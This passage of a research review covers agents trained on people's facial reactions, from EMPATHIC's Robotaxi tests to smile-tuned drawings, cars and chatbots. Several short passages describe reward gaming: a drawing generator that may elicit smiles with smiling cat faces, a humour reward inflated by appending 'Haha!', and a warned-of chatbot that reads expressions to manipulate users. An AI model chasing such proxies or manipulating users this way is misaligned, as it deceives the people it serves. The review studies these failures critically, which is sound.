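| Held-out episodes | The same 17 people | Robotaxi | No |
| Live learning | 10 new people | Robotaxi | Yes |
| Robot sorting | 14 of the 17 people | Sorting cans | No |

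The researchers set aside one of each participant's three episodes and trained the network on the others. The system then processed all the reactions in each held-out episode and chose the most probable ranking. Averaged over four training runs, its rankings were significantly better than random ones (p = 0.0024). Without the gesture labels, the result was weaker but still significant (p = 0.0207).

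This is the most careful of the three tests, but it doesn't show that the mapping works for new people. The network had already been given each person's reactions from two other episodes in the same session. The held-out episodes probably weren't completely unseen either, because the researchers had annotated the recordings before deciding which time windows to try.

The mapping also worked much better for some people than for others. It generally did badly with the same participants the authors had found hard to read when they tried to interpret the reactions in those episodes themselves. Some people may show very little on their faces when they watch a game, in which case a better network would not help much.

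In the second test, the agent learned during the episode, updating its six probabilities after each event and following a nearly optimal plan for the most likely ranking. Ten new people each watched one episode. Because of the COVID-19 pandemic, the researchers recruited friends and ran the test in their own homes. These watchers were not paid and had no practice session, so they had less reason to care about the score and may have understood the game less well. Cui and colleagues suspect that both changes made the results worse.

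The paper describes the outcome in two ways. According to the main text, the agent earned a higher return than a random policy in 9 of the 10 sessions, and in 7 it ended by giving the highest probability to rankings that lead to optimal behavior. *Demonstration of the EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) repeats this account.

The appendix gives a more cautious account. The final return was positive in 9 sessions and significantly higher than that of a random policy in 8, and a binomial test gave p = 0.0134. There were only 3 sessions in which the agent settled firmly on the two rankings that put passengers first. Cui and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is about 1.79 when all six rankings are equally likely and 0.69 when the probability is split evenly between two.

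The two accounts are compatible. The agent's best guess was right in seven sessions, but it was confident in only three. An agent that acts on its best guess can score well without being confident, as long as the guess is right. If the successful rankings in the main text are the two that put passengers first, an agent guessing at random would end with one of them a third of the time, and would have only a 2% chance of doing so in at least seven of ten sessions.

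The result is therefore encouraging for such a small test, and it is the only evidence in the paper that an agent can improve its behavior using the faces of people it has not seen before. But Cui and colleagues don't report what their friends knew about the experiment. Anyone who knew the agent was learning from their face might have helped it by deliberately nodding or frowning, which would have made the feedback explicit.

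As with face valuing, comparing the agent with a second one that received a recorded face would show how much of the score came from the watcher's live reactions. Each person could watch both agents without knowing which was which.

**Robot sorting.** The third test used the can-sorting robot arm, and the watchers received its rewards in dollars. Fourteen of the original participants each watched 7 of 8 preprogrammed movements, in which the arm reached for one or two objects.

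The rewards differed from those in Robotaxi, so the researchers trained the network only to tell positive events from negative ones and used its output as a "positivity score". An event in Robotaxi happened in a single step, but the arm took many seconds to pick up an object and place it, so they averaged the score over the whole movement and then over everyone who had watched it.

Their ranking of the eight movements by this average agreed well with the true returns (τ = 0.70, p = 0.034). The highest score, 0.163, went to a movement with a red bottle and then a can, and the lowest, 0.045, to one with a white box. Some placements were wrong, or at least odd. For example, a movement with a yellow can scored 0.087, below those with a red bottle and a brown box.

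This suggests that a mapping from a driving game can be somewhat useful for a physical robot, but only with people whose reactions it was trained on. The ranking also combined the reactions of up to 14 people, while a robot in a home might have only one or two watchers. There were only eight movements to rank, so reactions to one that looked unusually clumsy or dramatic could have changed the result without indicating which objects belonged in the bin.

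The robot did not learn to sort cans in this test. The software only judged movements that the researchers had programmed in advance.

### Why the faces didn't show which moves were good

A reward occurs only when the bus hits something. It would be more useful if a face could also show whether the bus was heading in the right direction, since the agent could then learn from every step. TAMER relies on people making this kind of judgment when they press a key. Cui and colleagues tried to train models to predict several quantities that would capture it:

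| Quantity | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Action value, Q*(s, a) | The expected return after an action, if the agent then plays as well as possible |
| Optimality | Whether the action was the best one available (1 or 0) |
| Advantage, Q*(s, a) − V*(s) | How much worse the action was than the best one available |
| Surprise | The difference between an action's value under the agent's actual policy and its value under the best policy |

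The researchers also tried versions of the action value and the advantage based on the agent's actual policy. No model ever did better than one that ignored the face and always predicted the average. As soon as a model began to fit its training data, its predictions for other data got worse.

Cui and colleagues propose a cause that they call time-aliasing. Suppose the bus turns away from a passenger at one step and turns back at the next. The first move was bad and the second was good, so their labels differ. But the network predicts each label from a window of several frames, and the windows for consecutive steps are almost the same, so it receives nearly identical inputs with contradictory labels. The best it can do is predict something in between, unless it memorizes tiny accidental differences that don't help in a new episode. Non-zero rewards cause less trouble because there are usually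 several uneventful steps between them.

The researchers mention another possible problem. They calculated the labels as if the game went on forever, although each episode ended after 200 steps. A move toward a distant passenger near the end of an episode might therefore have received too high a value.

A simpler explanation for the failure could be that people don't react visibly to individual moves. A watcher who sees the bus turn the wrong way may wait to see what happens next. Watchers may also disagree with the labels, since few people can work out the best route among six objects while new ones keep appearing. Preparing the data differently might fix time-aliasing, but it wouldn't help if people didn't react.

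One way to separate these explanations would be to train a model only on clear-cut moves several seconds apart, such as a sudden turn away from a passenger one square ahead. If the model still failed, time-aliasing could not be the main cause.

For now, EMPATHIC only handles events the designer has listed in advance. This was easy in Robotaxi, which had three types of object and three known rewards. With five types and five different rewards there would be 120 possible rankings, and with ten there would be more than 3.6 million. A kitchen robot would not have a complete list of the events that matter to its owner. It would also need a way to tell whether a frown was about the noise it was making or the cup in its gripper.

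### What has followed since 2020

The recordings are available to researchers on request as *Dataset for Paper "The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback"* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020). The files list the reward at each step of Robotaxi and whether the agent's move was optimal, so other researchers could retry the models that failed. No other group appears to have published such an analysis or repeated the live experiment with paid strangers. Later studies have followed up on parts of the idea.

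One of these is the decision to leave the task out of the reaction mapping. Qiping Zhang, who worked on EMPATHIC, later helped collect ratings of a mobile robot's performance from people who interacted with it in virtual reality. In *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, Zhang, Tsoi and colleagues (2023) found that facial expressions alone were of some use for predicting the ratings, but information about where the person and the robot were in relation to their surroundings was critical. A mapping that uses only facial expressions may therefore be easy to transfer between tasks but less accurate in each of them.

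*REACT* (2024) provides two more datasets of people's reactions to robots, along with their evaluations. It includes preliminary evidence that the history of an interaction affects how a reaction should be interpreted. This fits Cui and colleagues' concern that reactions depend on what a watcher has come to expect, which their mapping does not account for.

In *Why the face?*, Parreira, Bremers and colleagues (2025) also filmed paid observers, but at a flat rate of $15 an hour, so their pay did not depend on the outcome. Thirty people watched 30 short videos. Ten showed a person failing at something, ten showed a robot failing and ten showed no failure. The participants wore a neckband with two infrared cameras that looked up at the chin and cheeks. Each person first spent about five minutes copying facial movements to calibrate a network, which then reconstructed their whole expression from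 the camera images.

After excluding five people, mostly because of poor images, Parreira and colleagues trained models to recognize when someone was reacting to a failure. Models based on the neckband did better than those based on OpenFace or ordinary video, and they worked especially well when the training data included the person being tested. That supports Cui and colleagues' expectation that a mapping adapted to one user would outperform a general one. Unlike a fixed camera, a neckband also keeps the face in view when the wearer turns away.

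The task was easier than ranking rewards, however, because the models only had to separate reactions to failures from reactions to uneventful videos. A robot falling over during a soccer game is funny as well as unsuccessful, so a model could do well by detecting amusement. Such a model might misjudge a success that was also funny.

All of these observers had little to watch except the agent. *Signal or 'Noise'* (Stiber, Khan and colleagues, 2026) studied reactions to robot errors outside the laboratory. People reacted consistently and in varied ways, particularly in groups, and even volunteered information about the interaction. But they also reacted to things other than the errors, and the paper describes the signals as rich but "noisy". A robot in such a setting would first have to determine whether a reaction was about its own behavior. Cui and colleagues avoided this problem by seating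 each participant alone in front of a screen.

*Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) used brain signals instead of facial reactions as implicit feedback. It turned them into a continuous reward for training a simulated robot arm to move objects around obstacles. The arm performed much better than one that received only occasional rewards, and about as well as one with a detailed reward function written by hand. This went further than EMPATHIC's work with a robot arm, which used people's reactions only to rank finished movements.

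Kate Candon, a researcher at Yale, says in AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025) that she originally wanted robots to learn from implicit feedback alone, partly because a lab mate was working on EMPATHIC. Her more recent work combines implicit and explicit feedback. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people made pizzas with a robot that learned from their button presses (explicit) and from what they chose to do themselves (implicit). Combining the two helped the robot estimate people's preferences in simulations, and the researchers saw a similar trend with real users. People's actions in the kitchen are easier to connect to a particular preference than a smile is.

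## Models tuned on viewers' smiles

Smiles were poor evidence of reward in Robotaxi, but making people smile may be much of the point of a program that draws cartoons or tells jokes. Such a program can learn which outputs make people smile and produce more of them. *How to Shape the Humor of a Robot* (Weber, Ritschel and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that adapted its jokes using only the audience's smiles and laughs, and compares it with a non-learning version in a study with 24 people. *Learning via social awareness* (Jaques, McCleary and colleagues, 2018) describes using facial expressions to improve a program that makes simple line drawings.

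Facial reactions to drawings are easier to learn from than reactions to a driving game. The viewer sees one drawing at a time, so the software doesn't have to work out which of several recent events caused a reaction. It also doesn't have to predict later consequences, because a drawing has none.

### The code behind a drawing

The program, Sketch RNN, had been trained on a large collection of human sketches, each recorded as a sequence of pen positions. Its encoder compresses a sketch into 128 numbers, called a latent code, and its decoder turns a code back into pen strokes. Training keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution, a bell curve centered on zero. To get a new drawing, a user can pick 128 random numbers from that distribution and decode them.

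Similar codes tend to produce similar drawings. If people smile at several cats whose codes lie close together, other codes nearby are worth trying. Jaques and colleagues therefore looked for better codes to feed into the decoder.

The researchers first had to find out which expressions indicated approval. In a pilot, seven people viewed a total of 30 drawings and rated their quality while a webcam filmed them. A neural network measured the strength of each expression. The researchers adjusted the measurements for each person's average expression, so that a naturally cheerful face would not count as constant approval.

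| Expression | Correlation with rated quality |
|---|---|
| Contentment | 0.58 |
| Amusement | 0.55 |
| Concentration | −0.58 |
| Sadness | −0.41 |

All four correlations were statistically significant, but they are rough estimates. With 30 data points, the 95% confidence interval for the contentment correlation runs from about 0.28 to 0.78, even if the ratings are independent. The pilot mainly served to settle the direction of each relationship. These directions came from viewers' explicit ratings, whereas earlier systems with fixed expression values relied on the designer's guess.

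### Moving codes toward better reactions

Next, 28 people viewed 334 drawings on a website. For each drawing, Jaques and colleagues stored the code z, along with v, the average strength of the viewer's expressions while looking at it. They used these pairs to train a predictor, D(z), which estimates the reaction to a drawing from its code alone.

They then trained a second network, the generator, to change a random code z into a new code z′ with a better predicted reaction. More amusement and contentment counted as better, as did less concentration and sadness. The generator minimizes the loss

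L = −log D(z′)

In a made-up example, the code has one number instead of 128. Codes near 0 produce a cat with no mouth, and codes near 2 produce a cat with a broad grin. After training on viewers' reactions, the predictor gives the first cat 0.2 and the second 0.8. The loss is −log 0.2 = 1.61 at code 0 and −log 0.8 = 0.22 at code 2, so the generator learns to move codes upward.

A gate controls how far each code moves. If a code starts at 0, the generator's proposed value is 2, and the gate gives that value a weight of 0.75, the new code is 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. Without some limit like this, the generator could move every code to the same point, and every drawing would be the same cat.

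During this training, the generator learns to improve the predicted reaction and never receives a real one. The predictor was trained on only 63 to 69 drawings of each kind of object. A weighted sum of 128 numbers can match almost any 69 reactions exactly, even random ones, so a good fit to the training data would not show that the predictor works on new drawings. The generator could also have found codes that the predictor overrated, so Jaques and colleagues needed to show the new drawings to people.

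### Did people like the new drawings better?

Two double-blind tests mixed drawings from the original and tuned models in random order. People took the tests on their own computers, without supervision.

In the first test, 76 people viewed 536 drawings. The tuned model's drawings produced significantly more amusement (t = 2.31) and less sadness (t = −2.01). Contentment and concentration also changed in the intended direction, but not significantly. If each model supplied about half the drawings, the difference in amusement was about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small. The p-values for amusement and sadness are about 0.02 and 0.045, and neither would be significant at 0.0125, the threshold after correcting for testing four expressions.

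In the second test, 79 people chose which of two drawings they preferred. They picked the tuned model's drawing 2,843 times (61.6% of 4,613 choices) and the original model's 1,770 times. Jaques and colleagues report collecting 4,692 ratings and don't account for the other 79 ratings.

The statistical test gave p < 0.0001, but it treated all the choices as independent. Each person made about 58 choices on average, and someone who likes smiling cats will probably choose them repeatedly. Repeated choices from one person provide less information about people in general than the same number of choices from different people.

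Statisticians often allow for this by dividing the number of ratings by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the correlation between ratings from the same person. If ρ were 0.1, the 4,613 choices would be equivalent to about 680 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow from 1.4 percentage points to 3.6. If each person always made the same choice, there would be only 79 independent opinions and a margin of about 11 points. The margin would be wider still if a few people had made most of the choices.

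The tuned model would still lead under any of these assumptions about ρ, so people probably did prefer its drawings. But more ratings wouldn't show whether the method works for other kinds of object. Judging by the numbers of drawings, the test covered only five, including cats, crabs and rhinoceroses.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from viewers' facial reactions. Many of the original model's rhinoceroses were little better than scribbles, while the tuned model drew recognizable ones more consistently. Choosing codes closer to zero would probably have had a similar effect by avoiding the most unusual drawings. Jaques and colleagues could have compared their model with that rule, or with a generator trained on the same reactions shuffled among the drawings.

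### Smiles at scribbles

Some of the smiles had little to do with the quality of the drawings. Jaques and colleagues noticed people smiling at the idea of an AI drawing and at their own faces on the screen, and one person smiled broadly at a scribble.

Someone who finds the whole idea funny may smile at every drawing, but subtracting that person's average expression removes much of the effect. Hiding the webcam image would stop people from smiling at themselves. Neither adjustment removes smiles at an amusingly bad drawing, because those are real reactions to the drawing. In the pilot, better drawings tended to get more smiles, which is probably why the generator didn't learn to scribble.

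People also looked sadder (r = 0.25) and seemed to concentrate less (r = −0.16) the more drawings they had viewed. A cat shown late in a session could therefore seem less popular than the same cat shown early. Random ordering keeps this trend from favoring either model in the tests, but the trend still adds noise to training. The researchers could have estimated the average trend over a session and subtracted it.

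The site's address contained the phrase "facial feedback for AI", so some users may have guessed that their expressions mattered and exaggerated them. Jaques and colleagues describe the feedback as implicit, but they don't report what they told participants.

### A car steered by predicted smiles

A smile predictor can also guide an agent's actions. In *Modeling Affect-based Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration and Learning*, Zadok, McDuff and Kapoor (2019) used one to steer a simulated car through a maze. They reasoned that positive emotion is linked to curiosity, so a car might explore more if it headed for views that make people smile.

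The smiles came from people driving the car, not watching it. Four men and one woman, aged 23 to 40, each drove through the maze for about 11 minutes, told only to explore it. A webcam filmed their faces, and OpenFace 2.0 measured their smiles, producing about 64,000 frames. Zadok and colleagues trained a network to predict the driver's smile from the view of the maze.

They trained another network to imitate a human driver, using 50,000 recorded images. It gives a probability, f, to each of five steering angles. The car then chooses the angle a with the highest value of

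f(x, a) + γh(x, a)

Here x is the current view and h is the smile predicted for the view in direction a. γ is the weight given to smiles, not a discount factor, and Zadok and colleagues set it to 6. Suppose the imitation network gives 0.6 to driving straight and 0.3 to turning left, and the predicted smiles are 0.10 and 0.20. Driving straight scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and turning left scores 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5, so the car turns left.

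Each policy drove for 2,000 seconds, restarting at a random place after every collision. One of the comparison policies added a reward based on the body's fight-or-flight response, from earlier work by McDuff and Kapoor.

| Policy | Seconds before a collision | Area covered per trip (m²) | Area per second (m²) | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random steering | 7.6 | 108 | 14.2 | 230 |
| Straight ahead | 8.3 | 115 | 13.9 | 206 |
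| Imitation | 52.9 | 727 | 13.8 | 38 |
| Imitation + fight-or-flight reward | 87.6 | 953 | 10.9 | 23 |
| Imitation + predicted smiles | 79.8 | 1,059 | 13.3 | 27 |

Compared with imitation alone, adding predicted smiles made trips 51% longer, increased the area covered per trip by 46% and reduced collisions by 29%. These gains largely overlap, because a car that crashes less often makes longer trips and covers more ground on each. The car covered slightly less ground per second than it did with imitation alone, so the smiles seem to have made it safer, with no sign that they made it more inclined to explore. The fight-or-flight reward was at least as good at preventing crashes, but its car covered less new ground per second.

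The evidence for greater safety is also limited. If two equally safe cars drove for the same time, a gap as large as 27 against 38 collisions would occur by chance about one time in five. Zadok and colleagues also chose the weight of 6 by trying several values in the same kind of driving test and keeping the best. This gave the smile policy an advantage, because the imitation policy had no such weight to adjust.

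The researchers then used the images each car had collected to train networks for other visual tasks, such as estimating distance and labeling parts of a scene. For scene labeling, the smile policy needed about half as many trips as imitation to reach a given error. Its trips were longer, so it saved only about a quarter of the driving time.

Zadok and colleagues don't report how accurately their network predicted smiles. The network may have learned mainly that open corridors are better than nearby walls, in which case a reward for distance from the nearest wall would work just as well. They could have tested this by training another predictor on the same smiles shifted in time by several minutes. If the car still crashed less, the smiles would not have been responsible for the improvement.

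### Judging success by something other than smiles

Zadok and colleagues measured collisions, area covered and performance on visual tasks, so the car could not look successful just by increasing its own predicted smiles. But nobody watched the car and reacted to it, and these measures don't show whether it did what any particular person wanted.

Jaques and colleagues' expression test used the same kind of signal as the training. It shows that the tuned drawings amused viewers slightly more, which doesn't necessarily make them better drawings. The preference test is stronger evidence because people deliberately chose between the drawings.

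Jaques and colleagues report that the generator drew cats with larger, smiling faces. People often smile back at a smiling face, so the generator may have learned to make viewers smile without improving the rest of the drawing.

*Comedic Fool's Gold* (Larson, 2026) found a similar weakness in an automated reward for humorous conversation. The reward rose with the probability that another language model would start its next reply with laughter. Adding "Haha!" to the end of a message typically multiplied this probability by nearly 600 without making the message funnier. Larson added the word as a test and found no sign that the trained model had learned to do this. Removing laughter from the text before scoring blocked most versions of the trick, although some emoji still raised the reward.

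Jaques and colleagues argue that an AI motivated by people's expressed satisfaction would be less likely to act against their interests. But a home assistant that learned from smiles might tell more jokes when its owner needed the heating fixed.

### Chatbots trained on listeners' faces

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) extended the idea to language models in *Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation*. They used 1,656 recorded video conversations between people, averaging 31 minutes each. Software classified the listener's expression after each remark, and the remark received a reward of 1 if the expression was positive and 0 otherwise.

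The researchers trained a small model to predict this reward from the text alone, then used its predictions to tune Llama 2, an open-weight language model. The tuned chatbot doesn't need a camera, because it has learned what kinds of remarks tend to please a listener. But the listeners in the recordings were reacting to other people, and the same remarks might not please them coming from a chatbot.

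Lee and colleagues also used a rating each listener gave after the conversation of how positive or negative they had felt. They trained the model to divide this rating among the speaker's remarks, using the listener's expressions as a guide. Suppose a listener gives a rating of 6 after three remarks and smiled only at the second. The three predicted rewards should add up to about 6, and the second should be the largest. The training balances two errors: the difference between the predicted total and the rating, and the difference between each prediction and the reward based on the listener's face.

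Three hundred crowd workers compared the resulting replies with those of the untuned model. On conversations from the same collection, the model tuned only on faces scored lower on five of eight measures and higher on three. On conversations from another collection, it scored lower on all eight. Lee and colleagues describe its replies as generic, and one began "Okay that makes sense." This may be because listeners often smile at agreement and pleasantries.

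On the original collection, workers said they would talk again to the model tuned on both faces and ratings in 42% of cases, compared with 28% for the untuned model, 26% for the one tuned only on faces and 11% for the one tuned only on ratings. This suggests that the expressions helped identify the good moments in a conversation that the listener had already rated. The workers weren't the people who had smiled, and they judged the text without any facial measurements, so the result isn't circular. But Lee and colleagues trained each model only once, so they can't tell how much the scores would vary between training runs.

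*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) describes a follow-up in which a language model divided up the rating. The model received the transcript and written descriptions of the listener's smiles, emotional expressions, nods, gaze and voice. Crowd workers again judged the tuned versions of Llama 2.

On the original video conversations, the model tuned on faces alone scored lower than the untuned model on all nine measures. On a collection of emotional-support conversations, it scored higher on eight of the nine, but most of these gains were not statistically significant. Adding nonverbal cues to the transcript raised seven of the nine scores on the video conversations, each by less than four percentage points. The cues included the voice, so these gains can't be credited to the face alone.

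Lee and colleagues warn that a chatbot able to detect subtle expressions could use them to manipulate people. Their tuned model can't see the user's face during a conversation, but a system that learned from a live camera could base its next remark on what had just made the user smile.

No study from 2026 appears to have tuned an image, speech or language model on facial expressions. The closest work uses other signals. Hume AI's *Emotional intelligence for any application* advertises a voice system that learns from users' reactions and interprets their tone of voice. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded the mouse movements of 59 crowd workers as they read chatbots' answers, and used webcams only to track where they looked. Adding these signals raised a model's accuracy in predicting the workers' preferences from 55% to 64%.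 When the researchers used its predictions to tune eight language models, the models' answers improved nearly three times as much as with text alone.

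## What a face adds to a button press or a rating

An agent that can ask for button presses or ratings might still benefit from watching people's faces. Facial reactions could replace the explicit feedback, reduce how much of it the agent needs, or improve the agent's predictions when it has both. Testing each of these possibilities requires a different comparison.

| Claim | What to compare | What to measure |
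|---|---|---|
| Faces can replace explicit feedback | An agent that learns only from faces and an agent that learns only from button presses | Performance after equal time with the same people |
| Faces reduce the explicit feedback needed | Two agents that both receive button presses, one of which also sees the face | Presses needed to reach the same performance |
| Faces improve predictions when both are available | A model that uses the explicit feedback, with and without faces | Accuracy on people the model has not seen before |

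Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. Suppose someone smiles every time they press the positive key and at no other time. Their smiles could replace the key presses perfectly, but an agent that already had the presses would learn nothing from the smiles. A face that reveals someone's opinion only 55% of the time is too unreliable to replace a button, but it could still help an agent whose other evidence is evenly divided.

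The button-press counts in the face-valuing experiments are evidence about whether faces reduce the explicit feedback an agent needs. The museum replay comes closest to testing whether faces can replace that feedback, although real key presses still determined when the feedback occurred.

Both sides of a comparison also need the same information about the task, because an agent usually has that without asking or filming anyone.

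### Recordings that pair faces with evaluations

Marynel Vázquez's laboratory at Yale has recorded several datasets suited to such comparisons. For *Nonverbal Human Signals Can Help Autonomous Agents Infer Human Preferences*, Candon, Chen and colleagues (2023) filmed people playing an online game with a computer-controlled partner. One of the two *REACT* datasets covers a similar game with a small humanoid robot called Nao, and the other covers sessions with a robot photographer. The photographer dataset extends recordings that Zhang, Narcomey and colleagues (2023) first used in *Self-Annotation Methods for Aligning Implicit and Explicit Human Feedback in Human-Robot Interaction*. For *Predicting Human Impressions of Robot Performance During Navigation Tasks*, people followed a robot guide through a warehouse in virtual reality.

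| Setting | People | Signals | Explicit evaluation | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online game | 194 | Face, gaze and head movement | Surveys after each game and a final preference | Survey answers with and without these signals |
| Game with Nao | 72 | Face, gaze and head movement | Key presses during play | Expressiveness at different times |
| Robot photographer | 40 | Face, gaze and head movement | Ratings of each robot action | A model with faces against fixed or random guesses |
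| Robot guide | 60 | Face, gaze and body movement | Ratings during pauses | Faces, spatial information and other signals |

Zhou, Vroon and colleagues at Delft University of Technology present a dataset that covers the full range of how appropriate people find a robot's navigation.

### Predicting which partner people preferred

In the online game, a version of Space Invaders, the player and a partner each started on their own side of the screen and shot at rows of descending enemies. Everyone played two games. In one, the partner came over twice to help while it still had enemies on its own side. In the other, it helped only after clearing its own side. At the end, 116 people preferred the late help, 50 preferred the early help and 28 had no preference.

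Candon and colleagues trained models to predict this answer. The baseline models used people's responses to a survey after each game, which asked, for example, whether they had liked the partner's behavior and whether they had found it annoying. Other models also received 59 numbers per game that summarized facial movements, gaze and head movement. The researchers predicted each person's answer with a model trained on the other 193 people.

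They scored the models with F1, which balances how often the model is right when it predicts a given answer against what share of the people who gave that answer it identifies. They averaged F1 over the three possible answers so that the most common one would not dominate. A perfect model scores 1. Always predicting late help scores 0.25, and guessing at random, in proportion to how often people gave each answer, scores about 0.33.

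| Type of model | Best score with survey answers | Best score with nonverbal signals added |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Random forest | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Neural network | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.50 | 0.47 |

The survey is a hard baseline to beat, because someone who says which partner they liked more has nearly answered the question already. Beating it would mean that people's reactions contain information missing from their answers.

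However, the table compares only the best version of each model, and the models with nonverbal signals had more versions to choose from. Candon and colleagues prepared the survey answers in four ways (two sets of questions, each in two formats) and the nonverbal signals in 20 ways (four formats, each at five levels of compression). If they tried every combination, the left column shows the best of four scores and the right column shows the best of 80.

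Even if the nonverbal signals were useless, trying more versions would tend to raise the best score by chance. If the versions' scores varied independently around the same average, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the best of 80 would beat the best of four by about 0.03 on average. The real versions share many inputs, so the advantage would be smaller, but it could explain part of the gains of 0.03 to 0.06. A fair test would repeat the whole search after giving each participant someone else's facial data. If the scores rose by as much as before, that would mean the participants' own faces had not contributed to the gains.

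The highest score, 0.60, came from a support vector machine that also had information about the game, such as how long the partner had spent on each side. Every model that had game information also used nonverbal signals, so it's unclear whether the faces contributed to that score. All the models used survey answers, so the study doesn't test whether faces can replace those answers.

In a random forest that used every type of information, the three most important inputs were survey answers. The next two were combinations of nonverbal measurements, driven mainly by blinking, raised outer brows and lip movements, including lowered lip corners. The researchers don't list smiling among these movements. Blinking may reflect how hard someone was concentrating more than whether they liked their partner, but it could still help predict their preference.

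Facial reactions were difficult to collect and, unlike button presses, required webcam footage. The researchers recruited 360 people and excluded 166 because they withdrew, had poor internet connections or provided too little usable footage.

### Predicting ratings of a robot's actions

The robot photographer took six portraits of each participant and performed four actions before taking each one. It could tell a joke, ask the person to smile or relax, center its camera on their face, turn away, or move to a preset pose. Participants later watched recordings of the sessions and rated every action from 1 to 7 for proficiency, social appropriateness and entertainment value.

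Zhang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the ratings from facial movements, gaze and head position. They tested it on each person after training it on the other 39. Its predictions of proficiency were off by 1.16 points on average, significantly less than if it had always predicted the average rating. Its predictions of social appropriateness and entertainment value were not significantly better than always predicting the average.

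The network's input also included the action the robot had just performed. People would presumably rate a photographer that turns away from them as less proficient than one that centers their face, so a model could predict ratings better than the overall average does by learning a typical rating for each action. The researchers did not test a model given only the action, so the result can't show how much of the improvement came from the participants' reactions.

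Also, when guesses are scored by the average size of their error, the best single guess is the median rating rather than the average. If five people rate an action 7, 7, 7, 6 and 3, guessing the average, 6, gives an average error of 1.2 points, while guessing the median, 7, gives 1.0. The network was trained to minimize this kind of error, so it could have gained some of its advantage by learning the median, without using faces.

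The researchers did check the action ratings against another explicit measure, a short survey about the robot's overall performance that people completed after every portrait. The sum of a person's action ratings correlated with the survey at 0.63 to 0.68, depending on the quality rated. The action ratings therefore seem to capture much of what people thought of the robot, which makes the dataset useful for a better test of what faces add.

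In the navigation study, the robot guide sometimes led people efficiently to their destination, sometimes spun on the spot and sometimes went the wrong way. The simulation paused before and after each change in behavior so that people could rate how competent and surprising the robot was and how clear its intentions were. The researchers wanted to collect these ratings once and use them to train a model that would replace ratings from new people.

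Spatial information was critical for these predictions, which is consistent with people basing their ratings mostly on where the robot went. An agent already has most of that information, so the useful test is whether adding facial reactions improves predictions made from the robot's movements alone.

The F1 score for new people more than doubled when the researchers predicted only whether a rating was good or bad, instead of its exact place on the five-point scale. But the score for random guessing also rises, from 0.2 with five equally common ratings to 0.5 with two, so the doubling alone doesn't show that a model can reliably tell good performance from bad.

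### How many reactions are worth one button press?

If individual reactions are unreliable, an agent can collect several to the same behavior and go with the majority. Suppose each reaction is an independent guess at whether the person approves, and each is right with probability p. With an odd number of reactions, n, the majority is right with probability

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2

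Here k is the number of correct reactions, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n. With three reactions at 78% accuracy, either all three are right or exactly two are:

0.78³ + 3 × 0.78² × 0.22 = 0.88

The museum network's accuracy, measured by how often it predicted the key a person would have pressed, ranged from 66% to 78% depending on the condition. At 78%, the majority of seven independent reactions would match that key 95% of the time, while at 66% it would take 25 reactions. A single press that reflected someone's opinion 95% of the time would therefore be worth about seven reactions from the easiest group to read or 25 from the hardest.

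This calculation is too optimistic, because one person's reactions are not independent. Someone who laughs at one blunder will probably laugh at the next, so the software may make the same mistake each time.

Suppose the software reads reactions correctly 90% of the time for 80% of watchers, but only 30% of the time for the other 20%, who tend to laugh at failures. The average accuracy is still 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78%, but the majority vote works very differently.

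| Reactions from one person | Independent, 78% accurate | Independent, 66% accurate | 78% accurate on average, but one watcher in five is usually misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% | 82% |
| 7 | 95% | 82% | 82% |
| 25 | 99.9% | 95% | 80% |

With 25 reactions, the vote is almost always right about the first group and almost always wrong about the second. More reactions from the same people can't raise overall accuracy above 83%, and beyond five reactions they lower it. The additional reactions also make the agent more confident in its mistakes.

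A few button presses could solve this problem. If someone's presses usually contradicted the software's reading of their face, the agent could reverse that reading. Once it had done this for the second group, a vote of seven reactions would be right about 97% of the time. The agent would still need some explicit feedback to learn how to read each person, but faces would reduce the amount.

People's reactions also fade. In games 3 and 4 with the Nao robot, the robot's spaceship crossed to the player's side three times per game to help. *REACT* reports that players' faces moved significantly less on the third visit of game 4 than on the first visit of game 3, although the robot followed the same strategy. With the robot photographer, people's expressiveness declined slightly over the 24 actions but tended to rise within each group of four actions before a portrait. A vote that weights every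 reaction equally does not account for these changes, and the later reactions may be harder to read.

Collecting enough reactions may also take too long. The photographer chose from six types of action, so each person saw each type about four times. Even if the reactions were independent and 78% accurate, four would be too few for a reliable vote on each type. A person with a button could have rated each type after seeing it once.

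### Why one researcher moved from faces to a combination

In the AIhub interview, Kate Candon describes a woman in the online game who looked confused and upset because she had just lost a life for the first time and was wondering why her spaceship had disappeared. Without that context, her expression could have been mistaken for criticism of the agent. Candon says many strong reactions were to something the players themselves had done, and that learning from implicit feedback alone was "just so hard".

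Unlike the watchers in EMPATHIC, people playing a game or cooking react to their own mistakes and successes as well as the agent's. Information about the task can rule out some misleading expressions, such as the one that followed the lost life, but when two events happen at once, it can't always show which one the person is reacting to.

A button press is clearly about the agent, but Candon found that people playing with the Nao robot gave little feedback because they were concentrating on the game. Reminding them more often might distract or annoy them.

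*Towards Creating Better Interactive Agents* (Candon, 2023) proposes using reactions to decide when to ask for explicit feedback. If a player suddenly looked upset, the agent could ask whether it had done something wrong. The woman who had lost a life would say no, and the agent would not change its behavior. The agent would only have to tell from the face that something had happened, which is easier than telling whether it was good or bad.

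A fair test would limit three agents to the same number of questions, perhaps five per game. One would ask after strong facial reactions, one at random times, and one when it was least certain what to do. Comparing the first and third would show whether a camera improves on a method that doesn't need one.

### Learning from actions and buttons together

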